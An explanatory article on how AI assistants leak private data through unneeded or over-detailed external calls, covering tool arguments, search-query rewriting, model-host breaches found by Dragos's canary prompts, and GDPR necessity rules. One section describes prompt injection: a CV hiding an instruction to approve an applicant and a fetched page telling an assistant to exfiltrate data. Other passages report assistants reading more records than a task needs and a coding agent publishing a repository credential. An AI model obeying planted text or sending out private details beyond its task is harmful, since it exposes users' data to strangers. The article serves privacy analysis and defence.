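# Privacy and data leakage from unnecessary external calls by AI assistants

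## What an external call sends, and when it is unnecessary

An external call is a request that an AI assistant sends outside the system its user is dealing with. Web searches, page fetches, file uploads and requests to another company's programming interface (API) are all external calls. Assistants need them because a language model by itself only produces text and cannot look up today's weather or put a meeting in a calendar. But a call also reveals something about the user. A weather service receives the name of a place the user is interested in, and a search engine receives the search phrase. A recipient is anyone who can see or keep what a call contains, whether or not the assistant addressed the call to them, and the assistant cannot take back what a recipient already holds.

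Some of this disclosure is necessary. An assistant cannot get the forecast for Leeds from a weather service without naming Leeds. Disclosure is avoidable when the request did not need the call, or when the call included details the recipient did not need.

### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical case, the founder of a small firm, Orme Textiles, has confidentially agreed to sell it to a competitor, Brandt Holdings. The founder uploads the unsigned contract to an assistant and asks it to find errors.

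The assistant's software first sends the model the founder's question, the text of the contract and a list of tools it may use. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes the same first step. This step does not count as an external call, because the founder chose the service and gave it the contract. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) treats the connection between user and assistant as trusted for the same reason.

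The model now produces either an answer or a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own; it writes a structured request, which ordinary code carries out. The user does not have to ask for a search. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools, the model picks tools based on how it interprets the conversation. Here it picks web search, perhaps to check how the two companies spell their names.

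The model then has to fill in the arguments, the values that go into the call. A tool schema is a machine-readable form that lists the arguments a tool accepts and marks the required ones. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers tool calls, gives the example of a weather tool with one required argument, `location`, which must be a string of text and has the description "City name or zip code". Software can check that the value is a string, but the type alone doesn't distinguish a city from the name and street address of a hospital. Search tools typically take a free-text phrase, and Li and Xu identify free-text fields (queries, descriptions, notes) as the main route by which private details get into calls. In the founder's case, the model uses the contract to compose the query "Orme Textiles Brandt Holdings acquisition agreement", which the founder never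 typed.

OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. For example, a refund tool can get the order number from the application's own code. This advice is meant to improve reliability, but it also helps with privacy because the model can't add unneeded details from the conversation to an argument it doesn't write.

Data leaves when an external call is sent. For many tools, the deploying company's own application sends the call, so the company can inspect it first. Anthropic's web search and page-fetching tools, however, run on Anthropic's servers, where one request can trigger several searches before the application gets a response. A company using those tools therefore usually sees the search phrases only after they have been sent.

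*Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three channels through which a call discloses information: its arguments, its destination, and metadata such as timing and size. From the founder's search, the search engine gets both company names next to the word "acquisition", before either firm has announced anything. Encryption hides the phrase from a network operator along the way, but the operator can still record where the request went, when, and how large it was. Sometimes the destination alone reveals the subject, as with a request to a collection of cancer documents, even if the query is empty. MCP requests also carry fields that identify the client software and the protocol version.

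An assistant that operates a web browser discloses information through what it clicks as well as what it types. *SPILLAGE* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compares two shopping agents working for a divorced user with diabetes, either of which can reveal the divorce to the shop. One types "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" into the search bar. The other types only "glucose test strips" but clicks on a filter for divorce party supplies.

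The software then adds the search results to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it writes anything further. The context now contains titles and extracts by unknown authors, alongside the founder's instructions and the contract. The model may answer or call another tool, for instance to fetch one of the pages it found. Li and Xu cite an estimate of 5 to 20 tool calls for a single request. The ordered record of these calls, with their arguments and results, is the call trace.

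Finally, the founder reads a list of mistakes in the contract and may never learn that a search took place. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent private data from leaking maliciously or accidentally. The standard uses the word "should", so developers are free to skip this step.

### Three ways for a call to be unnecessary

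Most errors in a contract, such as a wrong cross-reference, an undefined term or two clauses with different payment dates, can be found by reading the contract itself. If the assistant would have served the founder equally well without searching, the search was unnecessary. Anthropic tells developers that summaries, translations and general-knowledge questions do not need a tool, but models often call one anyway. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) describes two patterns: calling a tool for something the model already knows, and calling a tool that is irrelevant to the question. In its tests, a range of models made an average of 0.93 tool calls per problem on school arithmetic that each model could usually solve unaided. Because arithmetic problems contain no private information, this is evidence of unnecessary calls, not of leakage.

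A justified call can still send too much. Suppose the founder had asked whether the contract gives Brandt's registered name correctly. The assistant cannot check that from the contract alone, so it has good reason to consult a company register. The search requires only the name "Brandt Holdings", and also sending the name of the firm that Brandt is buying would be over-disclosure. Li and Xu give the example of a user who asks about the weather near an oncologist's office at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The assistant sends the hospital's full name and address to a weather service that needs only the city and the date. A filter that searches for names and account numbers would not flag the address, even though it suggests a diagnosis.

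Agents can make the same mistake when filling in forms. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) includes a test that places an optional date-of-birth field between required fields for phone number and gender, to see whether an agent fills it in merely because it knows the date.

Calls can also be unnecessary because they are speculative. To save time, some assistants send calls before they have decided that they need the results. While the model is still reading the founder's contract, the software might already be searching for "Orme Textiles debts" in case the question comes up. If it never does, the assistant discards the result, but the search engine still has the query. Mohammadi and colleagues call these abandoned requests ghost tool calls. In their example, a tenant asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The assistant uses the results of a tenancy law search but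 discards those for available apartments, eviction law and personal-loan rates. The tenant never mentioned eviction or debt, but the recipients cannot tell that these searches reflect the assistant's guesses rather than facts about the tenant's life. Sending several calls at once is not speculative if the assistant has already settled on a plan that uses all of them.

A single search can have all three faults, but each has a different remedy. The assistant should not make an unneeded call, should remove unnecessary details from an over-disclosing one, and can delay a speculative one until it is clear whether the answer is needed. Removing details does not justify an unneeded call, because even a search for "Orme Textiles" alone shows the search engine that someone is looking into the firm.

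### Reading more than the task needs

An assistant can also retrieve more private data than its task requires. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that needs one vital sign from a patient's record but also retrieves the patient's national identity number and home address. This doesn't necessarily expose the extra data to an outsider, but it puts the data in the model's context, and the model can copy anything in its context into the arguments of a later call. For example, an assistant checking the contract might also open a valuation memo in the founder's files, and could then include the asking price in a search query.

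Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on 1,182 made-up cases, each of which the model could complete using only a minimum set of data that the researchers had fixed in advance. The smallest Llama model over-read, meaning it took in something outside that set, in about 7% of cases, the lowest rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest, at 52%. Models that completed more tasks tended to over-read more, but one comparison suggests that a high completion rate doesn't require a high rate of over-reading. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both completed about 86% of the tasks, yet GPT-5.1 over-read in only 21% of cases. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't describe current models.

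### Data minimisation and contextual integrity

European data protection law requires data minimisation, the principle that personal data should go no further than a purpose requires. How strict this is depends on how the purpose is described. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that companies tend to describe theirs broadly, for example as "improving services". Almost any data can serve a purpose that broad. With an assistant, the purpose can instead be the task that the user authorised. This standard is much tighter but harder to apply automatically, because a person or system has to work out which data the task needs from a sentence of ordinary language.

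Counting what is necessary does not settle who may have it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity addresses that question. According to Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, privacy holds when information flows in keeping with the legitimate norms of the setting it belongs to, such as health care, education or work. Five things describe a flow:

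- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person whom the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms of sharing, such as "in confidence", "with consent" or "required by law"

A change in any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. A patient's diagnosis may go to a clinic in confidence, but it should not go to a shop that wants it for advertising. Nissenbaum adds that such violations can also endanger people other than the patient, because people who fear that their medical details will reach the wrong parties may lie to their doctors or stay away.

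Labels such as "public" and "sensitive" are too crude for deciding what a call should send. A user's diabetes is sensitive, but a shop has to learn something about it if the user wants to buy glucose test strips there. *Say Something Else* (2026) makes the related point that a detail may be fine to tell a close friend, risky to tell a manager and unnecessary in a housing enquiry, so an assistant cannot protect its user with one fixed list of forbidden facts.

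Nissenbaum expressly declines to equate privacy with data minimisation. A patient can properly send a full medical history to a new doctor, but selling even a one-word diagnosis to a data broker is improper. For assistants, protecting privacy mostly does mean minimising data because, as Roh and colleagues explain, someone who gives an assistant a shopping task and access to their email expects it to pass on only what the task needs. That limit is one of the terms on which the user shares the data, but meeting it is not enough, because a recipient that needs a fact for the task may still keep it or sell it on terms that the user would reject.

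### Prompt injection, and leakage without an attacker

Fetching outside text also exposes an assistant to prompt injection, in which a model treats text from someone other than its user as if it were an instruction from its user. David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. This can work because language models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. A page that an assistant fetches can likewise contain a hidden instruction to exfiltrate the user's private data, which means sending it to an attacker.

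Most of the leakage described here does not require an attacker. The test cases of Zhang and colleagues contain no malicious user, compromised tool or injected text. In the study by Roh and colleagues, the observer is a website that records its visitors' behaviour, as shops routinely do. Li and Xu exclude prompt injection from their study and consider, among others, a tool operator who provides the service correctly and then analyses or resells the data they receive. Defences against injection do little to prevent such leakage. For example, a filter that checks incoming pages for hidden instructions will not catch an outgoing weather query that names a cancer hospital.

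## Finding out who receives an assistant's calls

A call trace shows where an assistant sent each call, but not where the data went next. When the founder's assistant searches for "Orme Textiles Brandt Holdings acquisition agreement", the trace may list only the search tool. The company that runs the tool may pass the phrase to a separate search engine. That engine's operator may show it to the owners of websites that came up in the results, and Brandt Holdings could be one of those owners.

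### Listing the recipients

Someone who has to limit leakage in a deployment can start with the call traces of some ordinary requests and identify the company that operates each destination. That company's documentation, privacy policy and list of subcontractors may name others that receive data from it. The trace alone will not show these other recipients, because a tool that runs on the assistant maker's servers may contact several companies during what the trace records as one search.

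Calls to the model need to be traced to their recipient, just as calls to tools do. Many applications rent their model from another company, which receives the model's whole context, including any uploaded files, each time the model runs. Users may never have heard of this company. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that a breach at the model host Fireworks AI had exposed some chats from Notion AI, the assistant in the note-taking application Notion.

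Some applications also use a gateway, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to one of many model hosts. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, every company that handles the request can see the entire prompt and response.

| Recipient | What it can see | How long it may keep it |
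|---|---|---|
| Model host | The model's whole context | Depends on the contract, or on a zero-retention setting if the host offers one |
| Gateway or reseller | The same as the model host | Depends on its own policy, which may differ from the host's |
| Tool operator | The arguments, the time and the network address of the sender | Depends on its own policy |
| Search provider | The search phrase, and sometimes a rough location | Depends on its privacy policy |
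| The search provider's suppliers | Whatever they need to run their part of the search | Depends on contracts that users rarely see |
| Owner of a site in the results | Possibly the search phrase, through a search engine's reports to site owners | Indefinitely, if the owner saves the reports |
| Owner of a page that the assistant opens | The full web address requested, and the time | As long as the owner keeps server logs |
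| Anyone with access to logs | Stored prompts, arguments and results | Depends on the settings of whoever runs the log |

The owner of a page that the assistant opens usually sees the network address of the assistant maker's server, not the user's. A link in the assistant's answer is different, because the user's own browser opens it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user who asks where to find cars for sale nearby. If ChatGPT's context includes the fact that the user lives in London, it may offer a link with "London" in the URL, and opening that link discloses the user's location to the car site. The call trace will not show this disclosure, because the assistant wrote the link but did not open it.

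Some recipients are inside the user's own organisation. Microsoft tells people who use Copilot Chat at work that their IT administrator can view logged information with its search and audit tools. An employee who asks an assistant about medical leave may worry more about their employer seeing the question than about the search engine seeing it.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI document about search queries

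Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook and other office programs and can read an organisation's files. Microsoft says that when web search is on, Copilot picks terms from the user's prompt and sends a query of a few words to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The query never includes an entire document, and it includes the entire prompt only if the prompt is very short. Microsoft also removes anything that identifies the user's account or organisation. However, words from a document can enter the query if the user refers to the document or has it open in the program where they write the prompt.

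Microsoft publishes examples of prompts and the queries that Copilot derives from them. In one, a user writes that their company is considering acquiring Fabrikam and asks for a summary of its finances and strategy. Copilot sends "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", which, unlike the query about Orme Textiles, don't disclose the acquisition or the buyer.

In a worse example, a user asks what a coworker decided about shipping the company's Contoso product, and Copilot sends Bing the coworker's name followed by "decision about shipping Contoso product". Microsoft notes that the web has no relevant information, so Copilot answers from the company's own files. The call is unneeded by the definition used here, and it revealed to Bing that a named person was making a decision about a named product. Removing the account identifiers does little to protect a query like this, since the two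 names together may identify the company.

The query also falls under different terms from the prompt. Microsoft handles prompts and responses as a data processor, acting on its customer's instructions, but it handles search queries as a data controller, which decides how and why to use the data and is responsible for that use. Its data protection agreement with business customers does not cover the queries. Neither do its commitments on HIPAA, the US law on health records, or on the EU Data Boundary, its arrangement for keeping European customers' data in Europe. A hospital that checked only the terms for prompts could overlook the weaker terms for a query that Copilot drew from a patient's file.

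Microsoft also promises to treat these queries as the customer's confidential information. It promises not to share them with advertisers or use them to build advertising profiles, improve Bing or train foundation models. But the page sets no deadline for Bing to delete them.

In Copilot's chat window, users can see the exact queries for 24 hours. The Copilot pane in Word or PowerPoint does not show them, although an open document can influence the query there. Administrators can search the queries in an audit log. Both users and administrators see the queries only after Copilot has sent them.

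Copilot's web search is on by default if an administrator never configures the policy, except in Microsoft's cloud for US government customers, where it is off. Administrators can also leave search on in web mode but turn it off in work mode, where Copilot draws on the organisation's files and has access to the most confidential material. Microsoft warns that switching off "optional connected experiences" in an employee's Office privacy settings does not stop web searches.

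ChatGPT also rewrites the user's question before searching. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a biotech researcher asks about cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT first sends one search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After reading the results, it may send other providers a narrower query, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025", about a drug the researcher never mentioned.

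Some of those words can come from outside the conversation. If the user has turned on ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts from earlier chats, ChatGPT may use those facts in a query. In OpenAI's example, a user who once said they were vegan and lived in San Francisco later asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". Including the diet improves the results, but the user did not type it this time and may have forgotten mentioning it. A list of what a search provider can see should therefore include facts from saved memories.

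OpenAI does not give search providers the user's IP address or account information to run a search, but it may give them a rough location based on the IP address. Restaurant bookings can disclose more, because ChatGPT can ask for permission to pass the user's name and email address to the booking service. The user can give permission for one booking or for all future bookings, and change this later in the settings.

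OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* states that searches by companies and universities go to Bing and, for subjects such as weather, sport and finance, to specialist data providers it does not name. The queries carry no user, device or session identifiers, but a rough location may accompany them. Microsoft's privacy policy applies once Bing has a query. ChatGPT for Healthcare uses neither Bing nor the specialist providers. Administrators can switch search off for a whole workspace or for particular roles, but the workspace setting does not apply to third-party GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT from outside the workspace.

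The consumer version appears to use more suppliers. Semrush, a marketing software company, quotes OpenAI's commitment to use Bing as the only third-party search provider for Enterprise and Edu workspaces and to give notice before adding another. Semrush found no such commitment for other users. In the consumer documentation it examined, OpenAI named only Bing and Shopify, an e-commerce company.

In September 2026, Peec AI, whose customers track how brands appear in AI answers, tried to identify the unnamed suppliers. It counted at least eight external providers besides OpenAI's own index, using public statements and data that ChatGPT's servers send with its answers. They include Oxylabs and a company labelled "Bright", which is very likely Bright Data. Both scrape Google, meaning that they run automated searches there and copy the results. Peec AI also lists Yelp and TripAdvisor, which supply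 local information, and two sources it could not identify.

These labels are evidence of where results came from. They do not show what ChatGPT sent to each company, how closely the supplier's query matched the user's words, or what the supplier kept. But a company that scrapes Google has to send it a search phrase, so Google can receive data even when the assistant's maker has no agreement with it.

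OpenAI, like Microsoft, gives no deletion date for queries held by search providers, and directs ChatGPT users to the providers' own privacy policies. Until a provider commits to a retention period, it is safest to mark that period as "unknown" in a list of recipients.

### ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console

In autumn 2025, whole ChatGPT prompts began appearing in Google Search Console, a free service that shows website owners which Google searches brought up their pages. The entries are normally short phrases, but some of the new ones ran to more than 300 characters and read like requests to a chatbot, including pleas for help with relationships and business problems. The site owners had no connection with the people who wrote the prompts.

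Jason Packer, an analytics consultant, and Slobodan Manić, another consultant, traced the prompts to a version of the ChatGPT prompt box, Ars Technica reported in November 2025. The box's web address contained the parameter "hints=search", which made ChatGPT search the web for almost every prompt, even when the question didn't require it. A bug also put the address of an OpenAI web page in front of whatever the user had typed.

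The prompts reached such unlikely readers because of that address. Google broke it up into ordinary search terms, including "openai" and "chatgpt", so websites that ranked well for those terms appeared in the results whatever the rest of the prompt was about. Search Console then showed the full text to the owners of those sites. No one had to click a result, because Search Console counts a page's appearances in the results as well as visits to it.

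OpenAI told Ars Technica that it had resolved a glitch that briefly affected how "a small number of search queries were routed". It did not confirm that it had been scraping Google. Packer and Manić inferred that it had, because a phrase appears in Search Console only if someone has entered it into Google. This is good evidence that the prompts reached Google, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI or a supplier sent them. Peec AI later found that some of ChatGPT's suppliers scrape Google, which makes it plausible that a supplier sent the prompts but doesn't establish what happened in 2025.

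In this case, ChatGPT made unneeded searches and disclosed too much in them. Without the forced search, many of the prompts would have stayed with OpenAI. If ChatGPT had rewritten the prompts as OpenAI describes, the site owners would have seen a few keywords instead of a personal story. OpenAI's fix could not remove copies that site owners had already saved. Search Engine Land, a trade publication for search marketers, has since discussed the leak as a possible source of data on what people ask chatbots.

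### Uploaded files and public screenshots

A coding assistant may send out far more data than a search phrase. In July 2026, a traffic analysis of Grok Build, a coding assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly found that it had uploaded 5.1 GiB of data but used only 192 KB, a ratio of roughly 28,000 to 1. The figures don't show how sensitive the extra data was or whether anyone looked at it. But programmers' folders often contain passwords, customer records and unreleased code, and a user who asks for help with one file has little reason to expect the assistant to upload the rest.

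Measuring the outgoing traffic would have revealed an upload of this kind, but a list of tools would not. The traffic doesn't need to be decrypted, since a few hundred kilobytes and several gigabytes are easy to tell apart. A deployer can run a small task in a large folder of dummy files and compare the volume sent with the size of the files the task requires.

In September 2026, researchers used the name PixelLeak for another kind of upload, screenshots that AI agents had left on public hosts. Agents take screenshots to read a screen or to show users what the agents have done. A screenshot captures everything visible, so an image meant to show one button may also contain a customer's name or an open email. On a public host, anyone who finds the image's address becomes a recipient, and the image stays available until someone deletes it. The host's retention policy doesn't cover copies that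 visitors have made.

### The Dragos test of model providers

The most extensive test of where prompts end up covered companies that run models, not search tools. From July to November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Moore (2026) reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the results included three breached providers and cases in which companies ignored zero data retention settings. Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request.

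Each prompt contained its own web links and canary credentials, secrets planted to reveal whoever uses them. Some were working keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, anyone who tried it must have got it from that prompt. Dragos could then look up which model, route and privacy setting it had used for that prompt.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how Dragos also mapped the routes. Dragos included the address of an image on its own server in requests, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time. It also sent slightly faulty requests. Each gateway wrapped the next system's error message in one of its own, and the nested messages revealed the chain of systems. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it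 could not identify. This suggests that even a determined customer may be unable to list every recipient.

#### Three breaches

Attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The largest theft involved a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider, one per request, during a few short periods in late October. The attackers took every key, tested some within hours, then searched for more credentials and tried to create users of their own. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, adds that the providers were also handling real customers' requests, and that Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

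Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies points out that a retention setting could not have protected such requests if the provider applied it only later. This explanation is inferred from the pattern and has not been established, but in the other two breaches some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention flag. HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

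In November 2026, an intruder exploited a flaw in software that the model host NEAR AI used to run its models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have read requests while the server was processing them, including those sent in confidential mode. The company found no sign that the intruder had opened stored conversations from its chat service. Deleting prompts quickly leaves less for an intruder to find in storage, but it does not protect prompts from an intruder who reads them as they arrive.

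Storing prompts for testing creates another copy. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the model host Together AI collected samples of customers' prompts and kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. One of Together's coding agents then published a credential for the repository, and an outsider downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. Together says it was authorised to collect the samples, but a customer who listed only "Together AI" as a recipient would have missed both the test collection and Hugging Face, which hosted it.

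#### Resellers and ignored settings

Other leaks required no break-in. On one marketplace for model access, which Dragos does not name, requests go to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers logged and read what passed through. One person on a home internet connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. Customers could also reach this marketplace without choosing it. Dragos found a gateway that was forwarding some of its traffic there without disclosing it, and the gateway's operator later told Dragos that it had stopped.

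Dragos also reports that systems at a Chinese AI laboratory, again unnamed, opened the planted links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero retention. Prompts sent to American companies hosting the laboratory's models triggered the same activity, so choosing an American host did not keep the data from the model's developer.

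In one instance, someone posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace application, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. People in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the full version must have come from a stored copy. KBY Technologies infers that the full prompt was stored. The episode is firm evidence that someone kept the link, but weaker evidence that they kept the rest of the prompt, because a log of links alone would have been enough.

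The Chinese developer MiniMax has since described such a log. According to the anoni.net article, MiniMax said on November 24 that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including some with zero-retention flags, and had stored the addresses and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said that it had found no sign of any other part of the prompts or responses reaching third parties, and that it had deleted the stored addresses and disabled the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed. The exposure of addresses matters to users because a private link can give access to a whole document, and opening it can reveal to the document's host that someone else has seen the link.

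#### What the findings imply for zero-retention promises

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the gateway reacted by removing three providers and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the entry points that providers offer for particular models. OpenRouter did not name the three providers, which may or may not be the three that Dragos found breached. It removed some endpoints as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of broken promises. It said that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It is now adapting Dragos's method for regular checks and looking for providers that forward requests to third parties.

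Canaries expose only recipients who act on them, so the test would have missed a company or thief that quietly stored the prompts, and three breaches is a minimum. A visit to a link shows only that some system read the address, which does not prove that a company kept the prompt. Dragos also recorded large American providers returning to open links after a request. Without a breakdown by provider, a customer cannot use the totals of two million prompts and three breaches to estimate the breach rate of its own supplier.

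Dragos did not test search tools, so the results give no rate for them. The weaknesses it found could still affect a search provider's promise to delete queries. Such a promise does not by itself bind the provider's suppliers, and deletion comes too late if an intruder is already reading incoming requests. However, the founder's search tool receives only one phrase, while every company between the application and the model can read the unsigned contract.

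A zero-retention setting is still worth using if it does what the customer thinks it does. On OpenRouter, customers who turn off training in their account settings avoid providers that train on their data, but not those that only store it. To exclude providers that may store data, they must change `provider.data_collection` from `allow`, the default, to `deny`. Setting `provider.zdr` to `true` restricts a request to endpoints with zero-retention status.

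Dragos also advises customers to choose the underlying providers themselves, check that privacy settings change where requests go, and avoid reseller marketplaces. It considers dealing directly with a first-tier provider the least exposed way to use an outside service, though a breach or data-sharing agreement at that provider could still leak the data. Running an open model on one's own computer removes the model host and the gateway from the list of recipients, but a local model that searches the web still sends its search phrases to a search provider.

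## What data protection law counts as necessary

A list of recipients shows where a user's data can go, but not whether sending it there is lawful. That depends largely on what the law counts as "necessary".

Suppose a user once told an assistant about having Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel condition. The user now asks when the clinic on Harbour Street opens on Saturday, and the assistant searches the web for "Harbour Street Clinic Saturday opening hours Crohn's disease". The search is reasonable because opening hours change and the model has no current record of them, but including "Crohn's disease" in the query creates the legal difficulty.

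### What the GDPR requires of a call

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK has kept a very similar version. It governs the processing of personal data, which means almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable living person, including sending it to someone else. Most duties fall on the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, rather than on the processors that handle it on the controller's behalf.

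Processing personal data requires a legal basis under Article 6, such as consent, the performance of a contract or a legitimate interest. It must also follow the principles in Article 5, including data minimisation, which requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose (Article 5(1)(c)). Because the data must be adequate, the principle does not always favour the shortest query. If a user asks for a clinic's opening hours, a search without the clinic's name would reveal less but would not find them. The user's diagnosis may explain the visit, but it is not needed to find the hours.

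Article 25 makes the principle a design duty. A controller must build data protection into a system both when choosing it and while running it, taking account of the cost, the available technology and the risk to people. By default, the system must process only the data that each specific purpose requires. A company therefore cannot rely on its users to find a setting that keeps their medical details out of search queries. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, applies this duty to assistants in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the perspective of data protection* (2026). It warns that an agent could breach the minimisation principle if its designers do not filter the arguments it gives to tools.

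Health data falls under Article 9, which also covers religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and a few other special categories. Processing such data is unlawful unless one of ten exceptions applies, and explicit consent is the most likely to fit a consumer assistant. The EU Court of Justice has extended the article to data from which a reader can infer sensitive facts. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, it held that a partner's name can count as data about sexual orientation (C-184/20). In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, October 2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer might be buying it for someone else. By the same reasoning, deleting "Crohn's disease" from a query may not take it outside Article 9 if the query still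 names a clinic that treats only that condition.

A search engine that receives the query without a name or account may be unable to tell whose illness it describes. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* summarises *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment in which the Court held that data with the identifying details replaced can remain personal data for the organisation that sends it, yet be anonymous for a recipient that cannot re-identify anyone. The assistant's operator knows whose chat produced the query, so it still has to justify sending the diagnosis. The search engine may have no duties under the GDPR, unless a name in the phrase, a network address or an earlier query lets it identify the user.

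### How the Court of Justice reads "necessary"

SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, required every customer to tick "Monsieur" or "Madame". The association Mousse complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, which rejected the complaint in 2021 because addressing customers by their title was an accepted custom. Mousse took the matter to France's highest administrative court, which referred it to the EU Court of Justice. The resulting judgment, *Mousse c CNIL et SNCF Connect* (2025), is a good guide to how the law applies to AI assistants because it concerns one small, apparently harmless item of data.

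SNCF Connect could not justify asking for a passenger's title as necessary for its contract. According to the Court, data is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to an integral part of the service. The company must show that it could not achieve the main object of the contract without the data. It is not enough that the data is useful or that the contract mentions it. A railway needs to write to its customers, for instance to send a ticket or announce a delay, but it can greet them without a title. The Court's press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), calls this "a workable and less intrusive solution". The Court also observed that a passenger who selected the wrong title would apparently still get the same journey.

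The other possible justification was legitimate interest, which has three conditions. The company must have a legitimate interest and tell customers what it is when collecting the data; the processing must be necessary for that interest; and the customers' rights and interests must not outweigh it. Processing is not necessary if the company could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively in a way that intrudes less on people's rights. For personalised marketing, the Court thought that a first name and surname would probably be enough.

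The railway and its supporters made several arguments that an assistant's maker might also be tempted to use. The right-hand column below extends these arguments to assistants, which the Court did not discuss.

| Argument in *Mousse* | The Court's answer | A similar argument about assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Using titles is customary | Custom does not make data necessary | Other assistants also put personal details in their searches |
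| Some passengers book single-sex sleeping carriages or need help with a disability | Ask only those passengers | Some searches need the user's medical history |
| Customers can object later | A right to object has no bearing on whether the data was necessary | Users can switch off memory or web search |
| Titles make messages more personal | Personalisation is unnecessary if an equivalent service is possible without it | Personal details improve the results |

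The phrase "just as effectively" limits the ruling. If leaving out a detail makes the search fail or return much worse results, the company can still argue that it needed the detail. A lawyer can review the ticket form once, but an assistant writes a new query for each request, so approving the search tool does not settle whether any particular query is lawful.

### Who is responsible for a call

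When a model decides to send an external call, the organisation using the model remains responsible for it. The AEPD regards an AI agent as a means of processing data, and the organisation that chose the agent remains the controller. The AEPD suggests comparing the agent with a human office assistant or an outside travel agency doing the same job, because the legal analysis should be the same. An office assistant who phoned a clinic to ask about Saturday hours would have no reason to mention the employer's illness. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also says that organisations remain responsible for the agentic AI they "develop, deploy or integrate".

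When a consumer uses an assistant supplied directly by its maker, the maker will usually be the controller. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal processing normally covers the user, but it does not extend to the company that supplies the service. When an insurer offers its customers an assistant built on a rented model, the insurer is normally the controller and the model's host is its processor.

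The position of the company that runs a tool depends on the call. The AEPD distinguishes several situations:

- The agent looks up something impersonal, such as a service's opening hours, and the tool operator cannot link the request to a user. The operator then has no role under data protection law.
- The agent sends an impersonal text to be translated or stored. The operator still has no role, unless it links the text to a user in order to provide the service, in which case it is a processor.
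- The agent sends personal data to a service that handles it as part of the controller's own task. That service is a processor.
- The agent exchanges personal data with an organisation that has its own reasons for holding it, as when a hospital sends treatment costs to an insurer. Both are controllers.

The Harbour Street search should be the harmless lookup in the first of these situations. Adding the diagnosis can turn it into a disclosure of health data, with all the duties that follow, even though the user would get the same opening hours without it.

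The AEPD would treat a service that receives personal data for the controller's task as a processor, but Microsoft declares itself a controller for the queries that Copilot sends to Bing. Under the GDPR, whoever actually decides the purposes of the processing is a controller, so a search provider that uses queries for its own ends is a controller even if a contract calls it a processor. A business that sends such a provider a patient's diagnosis therefore discloses health data to an independent company and needs a legal ground for doing so.

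If the tool operator is a processor, Article 28 requires a contract. The processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data secure and delete or return it at the end of the service. It may bring in another processor only with the controller's authorisation and on equivalent terms. A deployer cannot check whether a supplier meets these conditions if it does not know who the supplier is, as with the unidentified systems that Dragos came across.

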